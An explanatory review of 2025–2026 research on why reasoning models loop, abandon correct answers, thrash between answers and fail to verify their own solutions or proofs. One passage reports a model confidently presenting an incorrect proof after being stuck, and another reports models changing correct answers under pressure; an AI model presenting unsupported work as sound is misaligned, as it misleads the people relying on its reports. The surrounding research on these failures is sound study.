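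Returning to an earlier idea can help a model solve a problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, separate effective reflection, a limited series of corrections that contributes to the solution, from excessive reflection, which continues after useful progress has stopped. Brief changes of answer are also normal. When *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forced models to answer at successive points in their reasoning chains, the answer changed and soon changed back about three times per chain. Returning to earlier ideas becomes a problem when it gets in the way of trying new ones. Marjanović and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found this in DeepSeek-R1, which kept going back to ways of framing a problem that it had already explored.

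### Which models loop most

Duan, Pang and colleagues built a test called LoopBench to provoke loops (*Circular Reasoning*, 2026). It has 100 items for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long arithmetic (square roots, long division and Newton's method), and four require the model to keep track of a changing situation or a complicated set of conditions (the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes). The instructions tell the model to show every step. Duan and colleagues counted number loops, in which digits cycle, separately from statement loops, in which sentences or claims repeat.

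| Model | Type | Number loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | Base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-14B-base | Base | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking on | Reasoning, closed | 5.0% | 0.3% |
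| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | Reasoning, closed | 4.4% | 0.3% |

The Qwen3 rows give the cleanest comparison because each reasoning model appears beside its own base model, the version before reasoning training. Number loops are about equally common in both. Statement loops are about six times as common in the 8B reasoning model as in its base model, and the gap is wider at 14B. Pipis and colleagues suggest that this is because reasoning models learn from texts full of restatement and backtracking, which gives them more ways to get stuck in loops.

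Duan and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size and how often it loops, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. These findings are partly consistent, because in LoopBench's own results statement loops become rarer with size within both the distilled DeepSeek-Qwen family (44.9%, 37.1% and 36.0%) and the Qwen3 family (10.4%, 5.4% and 4.3%). Number loops show no such trend, and training differences between families matter more than size.

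These rates come from tasks chosen to cause loops. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, no model in the same study looped on more than three.

### From an impasse to a cycle

Duan and colleagues trace how a statement loop develops, mainly using a distilled 14B DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B. The loop starts when the model can't derive a solution but keeps going. It then writes more and more sentences beginning with "But" or "Wait", which are points of high uncertainty where the reasoning could continue in many directions. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 non-looping reasoning chains, these words were densest just before repetition began. They also received an unusually large share of the model's attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when the model computes the next one.

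Next, the chain starts repeating the same ideas in different words. Duan and colleagues detected this by sorting the sentences into 200 clusters based on how similar the model's internal representations of them were. The chain was already cycling through the same few clusters well before any sentence repeated word for word.

Once a model starts repeating text verbatim, the repetition sustains itself. The model attends mostly to the very beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. When the recent tokens are all repeats, they make another repeat more likely, and that repeat then becomes part of the recent text. The model's uncertainty about the next token drops almost to zero, and its internal state at a given word becomes nearly identical from one cycle to the next.

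A monitor that Duan and colleagues trained on these internal states predicted 64–76% of statement loops, depending on the model, usually about 40 or 50 sentences before the repetition started. It raised false alarms on 24–34% of normal chains.

The burst of "But" and "Wait" could be a symptom of the impasse rather than a cause of the loop. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some evidence that attention helps cause loops. When their classifier detected excessive reflection or looping, they adjusted the model's attention toward its pattern in normal reasoning, and the loop rate fell by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models. The result doesn't explain why the model reached an impasse.

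### Why a student loops more than its teacher

Pipis and colleagues look for the cause in training. They sampled 20 responses to each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 consecutive words or tokens (a 30-gram) appeared at least 20 times. This rule catches verbatim repetition but misses most cases where a model restates something in different words or starts over.

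OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on chains of thought written by a larger model, QwQ-32B, a method called distillation. At temperature zero, the student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. A student that had learned the teacher's behavior perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in learning. The student also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its responses to the hardest third and 13% of its responses to the easiest third.

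Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating lines that introduced it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

Pipis and colleagues returned to the problem about pairs of letters to see what the student had failed to learn. They cut the student's chain just before its final loop and had both models continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped. None of the teacher's did, although only some reached the correct answer. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and used GPT-5 to check whether each contained a key insight, such as that no pair may consist of two letters after G. GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations and 1 of the student's.

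### Why the easy step wins

Pipis and colleagues offer a short mathematical argument for how such errors produce loops. Suppose that at a certain kind of decision point, the teacher has probability 1 − p of taking the correct step, which makes progress, and probability p of doing something easy that leads back to the same point, such as restating a fact. This decision point arises in n equally common situations, each with a different correct step. If the student can't tell the situations apart, it must use the same probabilities in all of them, with q₀ for the easy action and q₁, …, qₙ for the n steps.

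Training sets these values to maximize the average log-probability of what the teacher did:

p log q₀ + ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ), where q₀ + q₁ + … + qₙ = 1.

Raising any one probability slightly improves the total at a rate equal to its weight divided by its current value. At the maximum these rates must all be equal, because otherwise the student could gain by moving probability from one action to another. So p/q₀ equals ((1 − p)/n)/qᵢ for every i. The weights sum to 1 and so do the probabilities, which makes the common rate 1. This gives:

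q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher gives the correct step a probability of 0.7 and repeating a probability of 0.3. The student also gives repeating 0.3, but it splits the remaining 0.7 equally among five indistinguishable steps, so each gets 0.14. Repeating is therefore the student's most probable action. Under greedy decoding, the student repeats, returns to the same decision point with the same probabilities, and repeats again. This happens whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p, so for p = 0.3 three indistinguishable steps are enough.

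Pipis and colleagues tested this by training a small model from scratch to walk through a graph. Five branches lead out from a central node, and only one leads to the goal. At each node, the walks in the training data moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the trained model often bounced between the start and the central node. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, whereas picking a branch at random would have reached it in 20%. The looping almost disappeared when the branches were shorter, which made the right choice easier to learn.

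### Making the same wrong choice again

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In a second version of the graph, the training walks followed one of the five branches at random, returned to the start if it was wrong, and tried again. A model that learned this perfectly would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, but it slightly favored some branches, and these errors persisted from one visit to the next. Its most probable branch was the same on 80% of consecutive visits.

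Greedy decoding always picks the most likely option, even when the preference is slight, so the model kept returning to the same dead ends. It reached the goal in 44% of tests and visited its most-used branch nearly 12 times on average. This resembles the divisibility problem, where the model restarted and made the same mistake. The similarity is only qualitative, because nobody has measured the probabilities of whole reasoning steps in a real chain.

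The model's preference for the same branch must come partly from what it learned, though having just taken a branch may also make the model more likely to take it again. Recent choices can't explain why the second most probable branch also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, because greedy decoding never selects that branch. When Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to favor branches not yet visited, the model stopped revisiting branches under greedy decoding and succeeded every time.

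Repetition strengthens both effects. When one training example in 1,000 was a pure loop, the model behaved normally at first, but its probability of returning to the start rose toward 1 as it kept looping. This agrees with Duan and colleagues' finding that repetition makes further repetition more likely.

### What temperature can and can't fix

Raising the temperature gives less probable actions a better chance. Here is how the student in the worked example would behave at different temperatures:

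| Setting | Repeats | Takes the correct step | Takes one of the four wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Student, temperature 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Student, temperature 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| Student, temperature 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| Teacher, temperature 1 | 30% | 70% | 0% |

At temperature 1 the student repeats no more often than the teacher and soon escapes the loop. But it takes the correct step only one time in seven, because it hasn't learned which step is correct. A version of the graph model whose training walks sometimes explored wrong branches showed the same weakness. At temperature 1 its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal in 72% of tests. Real models behave similarly. The OpenThinker students mostly stop looping at high temperatures but still write much longer responses than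 their teacher.

When the errors were small, as in the graph with five equally good branches, every temperature above zero that Pipis and colleagues tried raised the success rate to about 99%. At temperature 1, the walks were no longer than the teacher's. Raising the temperature therefore works well when the errors in learning are small, but poorly when they are large. On LoopBench, some number loops persisted even at temperature 1.

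Developers can also penalize repetition directly, but mathematics often requires repetition. Pipis and colleagues found that a looser definition of a loop wrongly flagged chains of reasoning that were only reusing a long algebraic expression. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) tested DRY, a penalty on tokens that would extend a repeated sequence, and found that it lowered reasoning accuracy by up to 14.2 points and failed to stop some loops. On five models, an improved version eliminated the loops that ran to the token limit, with no further loss of accuracy.

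### Do stronger models still loop?

The evidence on mechanisms comes from tiny models trained on graphs and from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, most of them released in 2025. Closed models from 2025 looped much less often. With thinking switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each produced statement loops on about two of LoopBench's 700 items. None of these studies reports a loop rate for the strongest models of late 2026.

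Stronger models can still go in circles when they get stuck. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, describes its attempt to prove an algebraic inequality that could not be proved. The model soon wrote that the problem was underspecified, but it kept trying and wrote several times that it was stuck. It then turned to a trivial case, setting the free variables to zero, and tried this 56 times. Finally, it confidently presented an incorrect proof.

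Padhi (2026), in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, reports restarts on a larger scale during two months of research with Claude. The model would propose a simplification, hit an obstacle, and then propose another simplification that had the same obstacle in different notation. Without intervention, these loops lasted for hours. One ended only after a calculation showed that every version required solving for roughly 70,000 unknowns.

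Padhi found two instructions that reliably stopped the loops. One required the model to state what would prove each new approach wrong. When it couldn't, the approach was almost always an old one in new wording. The other required the model to keep a list of what it had ruled out and check new ideas against it. This is one user's experience without a comparison group, but it fits Duan and colleagues' finding that in smaller models, a chain of reasoning can repeat the same ideas even as its wording changes.

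### Losing a correct answer along the way

A chain of thought can also contain the right answer and end with a wrong one. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, give an example from DeepSeek-R1-32B. After 4,000 tokens, the model had correctly counted 220 arrangements. It then double-checked, wrote that it might have overcounted, and changed the answer to 198. The researchers read 80 such cases. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In another 16, it tried a different valid method and made a mistake carrying it out.

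The paper also claims that beyond about 7,000 tokens, further thinking changes more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The evidence for this is weak. Each count of changed answers is supposed to cover all changes from a given length up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts should shrink as the starting length grows. Instead, the number of correct answers lost rises from 31 to 83. The experiment also extended the model's thinking by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to finish, which may itself make the model more likely to abandon a correct answer.

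*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) measured the risk more directly. The researchers found 379 points at which a 1.5B DeepSeek model already had the correct answer to a competition problem, and had the model continue four times from each point. Continuing lowered average accuracy from 100% to 96.4%. All four continuations kept the answer at 348 of the points, and most of the losses came from a few problems.

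Long chains can look harmful when they aren't, because accuracy among unfinished chains falls when correct chains finish. Suppose four chains are running and three have the right answer. If two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among those still running falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5B model's unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points. Better answers in the chains that kept going raised it by 8.5 points, but correct chains finishing lowered it by 16.8.

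In another test, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a false correction at 90 of these points in the model's reasoning, saying there had been an earlier error and giving a wrong answer. The model was right only 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when it could continue reasoning, which was almost as often as without the inserted text. Even a small model usually recovered from a false statement in its chain of thought if it could rework the problem.

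### Deriving one answer and writing another

Denying a true statement over and over is stranger, because working the problem again doesn't help. The best-documented example comes from the training of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic calls the behavior "answer thrashing" in the model's system card (February 2026), which includes part of a chain of thought about the area S of a triangle.

The model had reached the equation −½S = −12, so S = 24. Its next line gave S as 48, with a check mark. It then multiplied −12 by −2 and wrote that S was 24, but immediately gave the final answer as 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and then wrote 48 again. Several times it stated 48, rejected it in capital letters, corrected it to 24, and then returned to 48. It wrote that a demon had possessed it, accepted 48, changed back to 24, and then wrote that it was going to type 48. In its final response, it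 correctly derived S = 24 but gave 48 as the boxed answer.

The model repeatedly derived the correct value, 24, including in its last line of working. But it alternated between accepting 24 and contradicting it, and never settled on an argument for 48.

Anthropic traced the conflict to a wrong answer stored in the training data, which meant that training had rewarded the model for answering 48. Two methods of examining the model's internal activity supported this explanation. One traced the answer to an internal feature that promotes the output "48" and was already active while the model read the problem. The other, a tool that translates internal activity into words, produced a description of a classic geometry problem whose "standard answer is 48". The model had apparently memorized 48 while its own calculations gave a different answer.

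Wrong labels only partly explain thrashing. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reports thrashing over other things too, such as variable names in code, and concludes that memorized sequences of any kind may cause it. Thrashing appeared in roughly one training transcript in 10,000 and was about 70% less common than in Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered and gave the correct output, but sometimes gave up and returned something like an empty list. Anthropic had not seen the behavior in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and does not expect it at an appreciable rate in real use of Mythos Preview.

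A model's answer can also conflict with its reasoning when no memorized answer is involved. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found cases where models under pressure to change their answers kept a correct chain of thought but changed the stated answer. The paper attributes this failure to the step from the chain to the answer, whereas in the triangle example the conflict already appeared within the chain.

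The papers by Duan and colleagues and by Pipis and colleagues study repetition, but neither tests a model that derives a result and then contradicts it, so they don't explain looping denial. Pipis and colleagues' account begins with a model that has failed to learn the right step, whereas Opus 4.6 could do the calculation and had also learned the wrong answer that training rewarded. This work may still help explain why thrashing continues once it has begun, since every 48 in the recent text could make the next one more probable, but nobody has tested this.

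## Can a model tell its own right answers from its wrong ones?

In the triangle example, Claude Opus 4.6 derived the correct area but gave a wrong one as its final answer. A model can therefore derive the right answer and fail to choose it. Most experiments on how well models recognize their own right answers ask the model to reconsider a finished answer or to choose among several attempts. Nearly all of them use problems with a single checkable answer, so they reveal little about how well models judge written proofs.

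### Early attempts at self-correction

In 2023, several papers reported that language models solved more problems when they reviewed their own work. In this procedure, the model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and then answers again using the review. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains depended on information that a user wouldn't have. Some earlier experiments had compared each answer with the known solution and stopped once the model got it right, so the model retried only its wrong answers and could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

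Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this help. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the models scored as follows:

| Model | First answer | With help from the stored solution | One review, no help | Two reviews, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | – | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | – | 43.5% | 36.5% |

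Every model's score fell when it reviewed its answers without help. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. For Llama-2, the wording of the review request changed how much the score dropped, but none of the three wordings tested raised it.

A model that is usually right has little to gain from a review. Let a be the model's accuracy before the review, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

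change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s

GPT-4 answered 191 of its 200 questions correctly, so a review could correct only nine answers. Even a review that corrected all nine would have lowered the score if it had also changed ten of the 191 right answers, about 5%, to wrong ones. After two reviews, GPT-4 had 13 fewer right answers than before.

The models of 2023 mostly committed to a line of reasoning as they wrote it, whereas a reasoning model can revise its reasoning before it answers. Newer models also tend to improve their answers when they review them afterwards. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models. The largest gains came on satisfiability puzzles, where the model must assign "true" or "false" to each variable so that a list of conditions holds. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini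 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles, probably because a model can test a proposed solution against each condition.

Reviews helped less on the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected a wrong answer on 10.6% of the questions but changed a right answer to a wrong one on 9.3%, a net gain of about one percentage point. Stav and colleagues didn't compare a review with a fresh second attempt, so some of the gain on the puzzles may come from solving them twice rather than from recognizing errors.

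### Checking its own work and checking other models' work

Lu and colleagues compared 37 open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their verifiers only accept or reject solutions, which separates checking from solving again. Each verifier judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. The nine benchmarks included AIME competition problems, GSM8K, matrix multiplication, two kinds of logic puzzle, and four sets of questions that depend mainly on knowledge.

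Lu and colleagues mainly measured verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision minus the solver's unaided accuracy. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. For the two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain from self-verification was close to zero.

More accurate solvers tended to give more accurate verdicts. But they were more likely than weaker solvers to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Reasoning training had a similar effect on the Qwen3 models: it raised their accuracy as solvers by an average of 35.4 points and made them better at checking other families' work, but lowered their gain from checking their own.

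Part of this difference arises because verifier gain has less room to grow when the solver is already accurate. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the solver is right half the time, 65.5% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 15.5 points. If the solver is right 90% of the time, 94.5% of the accepted answers are correct, but the gain is only 4.5 points. A strong model checking itself is like the second case, while the cross-family average includes many weaker solvers. The low gain from self-verification therefore doesn't by itself show that the model judges its own work badly. The higher rate of false acceptance is better evidence, although a strong solver's remaining mistakes are probably harder for any verifier to spot.

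### Why a model misses its own errors

One likely reason is that the solver and the verifier make the same mistakes. A model that has learned a false formula will use it both to solve the problem and to check the answer. Lu and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring how similar different models' solutions were. Across 108 cross-family pairs, a verifier was more likely to accept wrong answers from a solver whose solutions resembled its own, and the gain from verification was smaller. This is a correlation, and the models' accuracy may explain some of it, since two accurate models will write similar solutions.

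The prompt told every verifier to act as a teacher marking a student's answer, whichever model had written it. So nothing in the instructions would have led a model to recognize an answer as its own and favor it.

*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared a confident answer that Qwen3-8B had reached partway through its reasoning with its final answer. When the two differed, the model had to choose between them without being told which was which. It picked the final answer more than 95% of the time, and rarely picked the earlier one even when it was right. The paper describes this as a bias toward longer reasoning, but the model may instead have worked through the problem again and made the same mistake.

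The other proposed reason is that reasoning models already check their work while solving. The older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models, which seldom showed signs of this, gained more from self-verification. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), GPT-5 labelled the rechecks in Qwen3-8B's chains of thought, and about 85–95% confirmed the earlier step. The remaining 5–15% caught a mistake, so checking while solving removes some errors. The labels don't distinguish rechecks that confirmed a correct step from those that missed an error.

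### Choosing among several attempts

Self-verification can also mean choosing the best of several answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), Jain had two models make eight attempts at each of 86 AIME problems. One of them, GPT-5.4-mini, produced at least one correct answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but chose a correct one on only 36 (41.9%).

Jain reports that the model recovered 36% of its "headroom", meaning the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. If b is the accuracy without any choosing, then:

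(41.9 − b) / (54.7 − b) = 0.36, so b ≈ 34.7

This baseline is presumably the average accuracy of a single attempt. Perfect choices would have raised it by 20 points, and the model's own choices raised it by about 7. The model could therefore tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the possible improvement. Gemini-3.5-flash, the other model, achieved 43% of its possible improvement.

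Jain also had outside models choose the answers. A stronger model from another family did 3.5 points better than self-selection, and a weaker one did 2.3 points worse. On 86 problems, those are differences of three problems and two. Even if only three outcomes had changed, all three would go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The results fit the idea that an outside verifier must be at least as capable as the solver, but the differences are too small to establish it.

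*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence from a larger experiment. The experiment varied only the checker, keeping the candidate solutions, prompt and decision rule the same. Three small models (4 to 12 billion parameters) made four attempts at each problem. If their answers disagreed, the checker examined one solution for each distinct answer, without knowing how many attempts had produced it. A fixed rule then chose a solution the checker had judged sound, or kept the most common answer if the checker had judged none sound.

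| Problems | Most common answer | Solver checks itself | gpt-oss-120b checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 88.5% | 85.1% | 93.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition) | 56.4% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| JEEBench (engineering entrance exam) | 24.0% | 21.8% | 27.5% |

Half of the problems came unchanged from these benchmarks, and half were altered versions. Self-checking lowered the score on all three sets, though the drop on JEEBench could be due to chance. When the solvers checked their own answers on GSM8K, they corrected 18 wrong answers but changed 57 right answers to wrong ones. The larger model corrected 61 wrong answers and changed two right answers to wrong ones.

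Agrawal and colleagues explain the losses by weighing the checker's verdict against the evidence from the vote. In a development sample from GSM8K, an answer that three of the four attempts agreed on was right 77.8% of the time, or odds of about 3.5 to 1. An answer that appeared only once was right 9.7% of the time, or odds of about 1 to 9. To justify choosing the lone answer over the majority, the checker would have to approve correct solutions about 32 times as often as wrong ones. The solvers approved their own correct solutions only 1.6 times as often as their wrong ones, too low a ratio to justify overturning any majority. The larger model's ratio was 47.5, and most of the answers it overturned had fewer than three of the four votes.

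The solvers often looked at the right part of the problem but misread it. In one problem, a girl earns $4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first four times. When checking a solution that paid her for every mowing, the solver copied that condition word for word, but repeated the misreading and approved the solution.

The experiment can't show whether using a model from a different family helps in itself, because gpt-oss-120b is also much larger than the solvers and has had reasoning training. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test how well gpt-oss-120b solves the original problems itself, which might have worked better than having it choose among a weaker model's answers.

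### Unable to correct an error, or not starting to

A model that leaves a mistake in place may lack the knowledge to correct it, or it may have the knowledge but never begin the correction. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in the user's message in one version and at the start of the model's own reply in the other. In the second version, the model continues from the error.

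In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the answer given is 3. The model corrected the answer to 2 and explained why when the user had written the 3, but it stopped without correcting the 3 when it appeared in its own reply. The model could clearly do the sum, so a lack of arithmetic ability doesn't explain why it left the second error uncorrected.

Tsui tested 14 open models that had no reasoning training, using trivial questions, school word problems and harder mathematics. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in accuracy when an error is in the model's own reply instead of the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, got 97.4% of the school problems right when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in its own reply, a blind spot of about 33% (1 − 65.5/97.4). The 14 open models had an average blind spot of 64.5% across all three sets.

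Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On the school problems, it raised accuracy from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% the models reached when the user had made the error. The models could correct most of these mistakes once prompted.

Tsui also found that the models' internal activity differs depending on whether an error is in the user's message or in their own reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the activity toward the pattern for a user's error raised accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size left accuracy at 1.9%. The way the model treats its own text therefore causes part of the blind spot. "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so it must work mainly in another way.

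Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, probably because of the text they learn from. Words such as "wait" and "however" appear a median of zero times per example in most ordinary instruction data, but 30 and 170 times in two large collections of reasoning traces. Qwen3-14B recovered from only 11.7% of the errors planted in its replies with its thinking mode off, compared with 84.3% with thinking on and 86.8% with thinking off and "Wait" added.

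Planted errors are easier to correct than a model's real ones, because the model might never have made them. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes in a user's message, as if someone else had made them. The models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test. For the mistakes it corrected, the model had the knowledge but hadn't used it. The others could be mistakes it was unable to correct, or ones it could have corrected with a better prompt. These low rates are consistent with Lu and colleagues' results, where models accepted their own wrong answers even though the prompt attributed them to a student.

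### Do stronger models check themselves worse?

Lu and colleagues advise against using strong reasoning models as their own verifiers, and Jain argues that the gap between finding a correct answer and choosing it widens as models become more capable. These claims concern how much checking improves a model's results. A stronger model can judge its answers more accurately and still gain less from checking them, because it has fewer mistakes to find.

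The results from Stav and colleagues make it possible to separate the two. They report how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, which gives the share of each kind that changed. These are the rates for the open-ended questions in BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
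| Mistral Large | 17% | 15% | 24% | +8.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 14% | 24% | +3.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 35% | 22% | 7% | +11.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38% | 24% | 25% | +5.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 9% | 0.5% | +1.4 points |

Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model, had the least to gain from a review and gained the least. By this measure it was also the safest to ask for one, because it was far better than the others at leaving correct answers alone. If it had changed right answers to wrong ones at Mistral's rate, its accuracy would have fallen by almost 18 points. It fixed the smallest share of its wrong answers, perhaps because the questions it still got wrong were the hardest.

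Other strong models do lose accuracy when they review their own answers. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BiVerify*, tested four simple self-review methods on 170 competition problems. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash started at 44.1%, and every method improved its score, by between 0.6 and 6.5 points. With thinking on, the same model started at 88.8%, and every method lowered its score, to between 81.8% and 86.5%, a net loss of 4 to 12 problems. Some of the losses may be replies in which the grading program couldn't find an answer, which Zou and colleagues count as wrong.

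Review can still help a model that uses thinking. GPT-5.4-mini, on its low-effort thinking setting, started at 50.6% and gained at least 10 percentage points from each of the four methods. Before review, it had about half of the problems left to fix, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 19 problems left.

The evidence on size is also mixed. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 study of self-improvement, found that the gain from self-verification grew with the computing used in a model's initial training. Lu and colleagues point out that this study used older model families, and they also found larger gains in older models. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found no consistent improvement in self-verification with size. Jain's claim that the gap widens with ability is based on two models, and the gap could widen even if more able models judged their answers equally well.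 For example, a model that recovers 40% of its headroom misses 6 points if the headroom is 10 points and 12 points if it is 20.

A weak check can still be useful when a developer applies it to many solutions. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-4B trained on solutions it had generated and filtered itself, and its score on the 2026 AIME rose by 10 points. However, in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues found that models that solve problems well remain weak at verifying their own answers.

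None of these experiments includes a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra. The strongest models tested were Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and their results support different conclusions. Competition problems are also becoming less useful for testing this. A model stronger than DeepSeek-V4-Flash would probably get fewer than 19 of the 170 problems wrong, too few to measure reliably how often it notices its own mistakes.

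## Can models judge whether a written proof is valid?

A model can check a final answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results, but it can't check a proof this way. Even if it knows that the theorem is true, or knows another proof of it, it still has to work out whether the given argument holds. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the stronger models judged proofs better than chance. But many accepted a large share of flawed proofs, and the same model could reach different verdicts when its instructions changed.

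### A test built from hard cases

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues released VerifierBench, the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests proof checking. It contains 888 proofs that leading models wrote for problems ranging from undergraduate exams to doctoral qualifying exams. Experts with doctoral-level training checked each proof for the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it, and explained what was wrong. The benchmark excludes formats such as true-or-false questions, so there is usually no correct final answer that could bias a verifier in the proof's favor.

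One of the proofs is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, an error the expert marked as recoverable. The fatal error comes at step 9. The argument up to that point is that a shortest curve, if there is one, must be a circle, but no step shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest whole number: any whole number above 1 has a larger square, so if there is a largest whole number, it must be 1. An annotator who stopped at the first error would have recorded only the mixed-up signs.

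A proof counts as valid only if the experts found no error of either kind, so a single slip in notation is enough for it to count as invalid. Some of the flawed proofs that verifiers accepted may therefore have been sound apart from a small slip.

Kong and colleagues also selected proofs that were hard to judge. They had an open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, check each candidate several times and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. The same models would probably score higher on ordinary proofs. The results are weak evidence about self-verification because several models wrote the proofs, so each verifier was mostly judging other models' work.

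### Lenient and strict verifiers

These scores are for the verdicts alone. The last column assumes that 40% of the proofs are valid, which is about how often Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in writing proofs for the benchmark's doctoral-level problems.

| Model, July 2026 | TPR | TNR | Precision if 40% are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 51% |
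| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 55% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 56% |

The precision comes from this formula:

precision = (0.4 × TPR) / (0.4 × TPR + 0.6 × (1 − TNR))

For Claude Opus 4.8 this is 0.386 / (0.386 + 0.373), or 51%, and for GPT-5.5 0.316 / (0.316 + 0.160), or 66%. The verifier gain over the unaided 40% is 11 percentage points for Claude and 26 for GPT-5.5.

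GPT-5.5 has higher precision than Claude, but it also rejects more valid proofs. Out of 1,000 proofs, 400 of them valid, GPT-5.5 would wrongly reject 84 and Claude would wrongly reject 14. Someone who must avoid losing valid proofs, and has time to read everything that passes, might prefer Claude, the more lenient verifier.

GPT-5.5 was better than Claude at telling valid proofs from invalid ones, not just stricter, at least with the prompt that Kong and colleagues used. If someone randomly rejected enough of the proofs Claude accepts to lower its TPR to GPT-5.5's 78.9%, Claude's TNR would rise only to about 49%, far below GPT-5.5's 73.3%.

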